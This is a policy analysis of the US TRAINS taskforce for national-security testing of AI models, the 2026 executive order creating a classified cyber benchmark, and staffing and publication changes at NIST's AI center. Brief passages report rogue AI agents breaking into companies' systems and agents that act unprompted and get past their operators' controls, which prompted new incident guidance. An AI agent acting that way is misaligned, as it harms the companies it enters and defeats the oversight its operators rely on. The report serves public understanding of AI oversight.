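The taskforce's existence is the best supported of these claims, although the independent evidence, from the Department of Energy and PNNL, dates from 2024. We know of no comparable evidence from a member after June 2025. For the spring of 2026 we rely on NIST, which consistently described TRAINS as an existing group led by CAISI in its slides, minutes and two web pages. NIST would have gained little by inventing a group whose supposed members could easily deny its existence.

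There is less evidence that the members met. NIST described TRAINS as "CAISI-convened" and mentioned regular feedback, but it has given no date, agenda or attendance for any meeting after the reorganization. No member agency has publicly described one either.

The best evidence on testing is a single line in the March minutes, where NIST recorded that, as part of the taskforce, it provides the infrastructure for agencies such as the NSA, Homeland Security and the Energy Department to test AI models for specific national security vulnerabilities. This is more concrete than anything in the May announcement, and it describes a larger role for the other agencies than giving feedback. It also suggests a sensible division of labor, in which NIST supplies the means of testing and the agencies decide what to look for.

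Still, the line is a short summary of a presentation by four speakers, and it could describe either regular practice or a service on offer. NIST was more cautious in the accompanying slides, where it listed joint evaluations among the taskforce's goals and gave no results. Another goal was still to "operationalize" the collaboration, which is odd 16 months after the launch. The advisers might have cleared this up, but the minutes list no discussion of TRAINS after the presentation.

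Another goal was to distribute findings to national security agencies to use in their own work. Those findings could be useful without becoming public, so the lack of a published TRAINS report is not strong evidence that the taskforce stopped working. But without a published report, nobody outside the government has confirmed that any test was the taskforce's.

TRAINS probably did some work in early 2026. If it had stopped permanently after June 2025, it would be hard to explain what NIST told its advisers in March, more than a month before it had new agreements to promote. A temporary lapse is much harder to rule out. NIST's phrase "continued to expand" implies that the work never stopped, but the public record would look much the same if the members had stopped meeting in the summer of 2025 and started again that winter.

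## Has the testing system of 2026 overtaken the taskforce?

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST reported that TRAINS was still growing, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a second way to examine frontier models before release. Under it, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough at cyber operations to need special handling. The new system seems to have overtaken TRAINS on cyber risks. The order does not cover nuclear, chemical or biological risks, and no other group has visibly taken over the taskforce's work on them. But there has been no public sign since May that the taskforce is still doing that work.

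### How the order works

The testing rules take up one section of the order, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system: Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who was to act through the director of NIST. The process has five steps:

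1. The three departments develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Defense officials.
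4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. Every step depends on the developer's consent, since Trump ruled out using this section to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. A company that never asks about its model breaks no rule, though it gives up early contact with the government.

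Commerce has a small part. NIST's director has a say in how the three departments design the benchmark and the framework, but is not one of the officials the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. Trump did not mention CAISI, TRAINS, the Energy Department or NIH in the order, but the three departments may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include any of them.

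The taskforce could have been a natural place for the benchmark, because the NSA, CISA and NIST all belonged to it. Perhaps the White House wanted officials who can commit their agencies, whereas TRAINS is a group of experts. Treasury, which was not a founding member of the taskforce, is one of the three departments in charge. It also leads a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, in which the NSA and CISA have advisory roles.

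The order took less cyber testing from TRAINS than it might seem, because Biden's 2024 memorandum had already assigned classified tests of offensive cyber capability to the NSA. Trump added a threshold, an official who applies it, and a way for developers to bring in an unreleased model. The last of these matters most for the taskforce, because contact with developers was the main thing its chair had to offer the other members. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page under its newest name, still describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. But a company with a model that is very good at hacking now has a reason to talk to the NSA first.

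The threshold depends on cyber capability alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, so the order would not give the government early access to it. Access would depend on the voluntary agreements that CAISI signed or renegotiated by May, which the order does not change.

### The August framework

The departments finished roughly on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the voluntary framework, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Those break-ins help explain why the government put cyber risks first.

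The administration refused to release key documents about the framework, so the public can't check whether the final version gave CAISI or other members of TRAINS a role that the order hadn't given them. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, so a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered.

### Turnover at the center

The center that chairs TRAINS lost two directors in 2026, while the NSA gained authority. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that one director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

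This turnover probably hurt the taskforce more than it hurt the center's own testing. Technical staff can run a benchmark without a permanent director, but an acting director who also runs the whole of NIST has little time to persuade other agencies to keep lending experts.

In the autumn the center became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes. The NSA's AI Security Center likewise became the Super Intelligence Security Center. We can infer little about policy from the renaming, because the duties on CAISSI's page are the six that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

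A change in who directs the staff could matter more. A reported plan from October would move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account shows that the center has been formally transferred, and it remains part of the Commerce Department.

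### What the center stopped publishing

Miller (2026) reported on 9 June, in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. This is a short article on an investment website, so it is weak evidence that Cairncross gave the order. The halt itself is better supported, since the AP reported that Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain systems.

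The halt was not complete, at least at first. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than five weeks after Miller's report. CAISI judged this Chinese model, which anyone can download, to be about as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models tested for comparison. These subjects are closer to the taskforce's field than most of CAISI's earlier published work on Chinese models, but NIST credits no other agency in its announcement. Cairncross may have meant only American models, or the White House may have allowed an exception.

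In October, the center published a chemistry benchmark with the company Scale AI and issued guidance on AI incidents with two other agencies, so the AP's statement in November that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's list of AI news.

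The center still publishes methods, but it no longer publishes most of its findings about particular models. The chemistry benchmark and the uplift draft resemble the taskforce's founding tasks, but NIST presented the draft as CAISI's work, and the center's partner on the benchmark was a company.

The loss of model reports also makes the taskforce harder to observe, because those reports were a likely place for NIST to credit other agencies, as it did once in September 2025.

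### Where the founding members went

NIST listed the taskforce's founding members in 2024. Most of those with cyber expertise have a place in the new system, but the others are harder to trace.

| Founding member | Part in EO 14409 | Other public activity since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, now CAISSI (chair) | None by name; NIST's director is consulted on the design | Publishes methods; wrote incident guidance with the NSA and CISA |
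| NSA | Helps build the benchmark; its director designates models | Wrote the incident guidance with CAISSI and CISA |
| Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office | None by name; other Defense officials may be consulted on designations | None known on model testing |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmark; its director is consulted on designations | Wrote the incident guidance with CAISSI and the NSA |
| Energy and its laboratories | None by name | On CAISSI's list of partner agencies |
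| NIH | None by name | None known on model testing |

The incident guidance is the best evidence that members of the taskforce still work together. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and one is to notify the government. The agencies were concerned with agents that take significant actions without being told to and that get past their operator's controls. This brings back a subject close to the "system autonomy" that Lutnick dropped from the center's list of risks in 2025.

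The NSA (2026) announced that its security center had joined CAISI and CISA in issuing the guidance. All three issued it under their own names and did not present it as a product of TRAINS. Three members can write guidance without a standing taskforce, and writing guidance is different from testing a model. Still, their experts were evidently in contact in the autumn of 2026, so the working relationships that TRAINS needs had not broken down.

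CISA's position is weaker than the table suggests. The order made it responsible for helping federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and had scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. It also lacked a permanent director, and Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, was due before the Senate on 19 November. Five days later, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a wider "leadership vacuum" in the government's cyber posts. With this shortage of people, CISA may struggle to staff the new benchmark and the taskforce at the same time.

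There is little evidence about the Energy Department's role. CAISI's page lists it among the agencies the center will coordinate with, but NIST copied that list from Lutnick's 2025 statement, so the listing is weak evidence of current work. The instruction for the department to test models for nuclear risks lapsed with Biden's memorandum three days after Trump signed the order, but nothing public indicates that the testing stopped. NIH last appeared among the taskforce's members in NIST's March 2026 slides, and no later document connects it with testing frontier models.

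### The White House has a different task force

Since October, "the AI task force" in news stories has usually referred to the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House launched early that month. Unlike TRAINS, it is a policy body. According to Open Magazine, Trump created it to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote that the task force's purpose is to carry out an accord between AI companies. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised in the accord to provide stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Nguyen expected Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and Trump's new AI czar, to let the companies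 set up a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members.

Nguyen saw a danger in letting the companies alone decide what to measure. He proposed a "national security bridge" through which the security agencies would help set priorities. A national laboratory or federally funded research center with experience of testing frontier AI would run it, and he gave Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as examples. Sandia is one of the ten laboratories that joined TRAINS in 2024, and much of the taskforce's purpose was to link security experts with AI developers. Nguyen had held a senior post at another founding member, so he may well have known about TRAINS. His proposal suggests that he did not think the taskforce was an adequate bridge, though he may simply have wanted an organization with its own staff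 and buildings.

*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted on 5 October that CISA had no visible role in the White House task force's project. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. This is not evidence that CISA left TRAINS, though readers who confuse the two groups could easily conclude that it did.

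### No public mention of TRAINS since May

NIST (2026) made the latest dated official mention of TRAINS on 5 May, in an announcement about its testing agreements. One news search and one web search turned up nothing later, but they could easily have missed a line in a budget document, meeting minutes or a scientist's biography.

The lack of any mention of TRAINS in the seven months since May 2026 is weak evidence that the taskforce has closed. An executive order would not normally list groups of experts, and guidance by three agencies needs to name only those agencies. CAISI's page is a more likely place to mention a taskforce that the center leads, but its earlier wording did not mention TRAINS either. NIST also went nine months without mentioning the taskforce after June 2025 and then described it as active.

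### Secrecy and outside checks

The government has good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on which model can break into which kind of system would help attackers choose their tools. Developers could also train their models on a published benchmark, which would make the scores worthless. These reasons apply most strongly to the NSA's tests, which may draw on secret knowledge of real operations.

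The drawback is that mistakes become harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's power, since Treasury and CISA help set the threshold, but they are also inside the government, and one official makes the final decision. Liu also pointed out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so outsiders cannot judge why one company gets early access to a powerful model and another does not.

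Liu proposed keeping the benchmark classified and bringing in assessors who already have secure facilities. The Defense Department would choose them from federally funded research centers such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. Liu accepted that the extra step would take time and money but thought this manageable, because the centers already work under Defense contracts.

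Those contracts are also the proposal's weak point, because the centers depend for money on the department that includes the NSA, though not on AI companies. TRAINS could provide a similar check from inside the government, since Energy Department scientists and CAISI's staff do not answer to the NSA. However, the order does not require the NSA to show them anything.

### Closeness to the White House

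According to one of two views the AP reported, the center's new reporting line could bring it closer to Trump and give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The taskforce could gain too, because other departments are more likely to lend experts to an office that has the president's attention. The center needs support, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more funding.

Critics feared that the White House would politicize judgments on everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Interference could also hurt the taskforce, because the NSA and the Energy Department would have less use for CAISSI's results if they suspected someone had edited them.

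The AP reported no altered findings and no increase in the center's budget. The White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISSI. If the three senior officials do move, the clearest effect for now would be on staffing, because a small office without a permanent director would have fewer experienced people left to run TRAINS.
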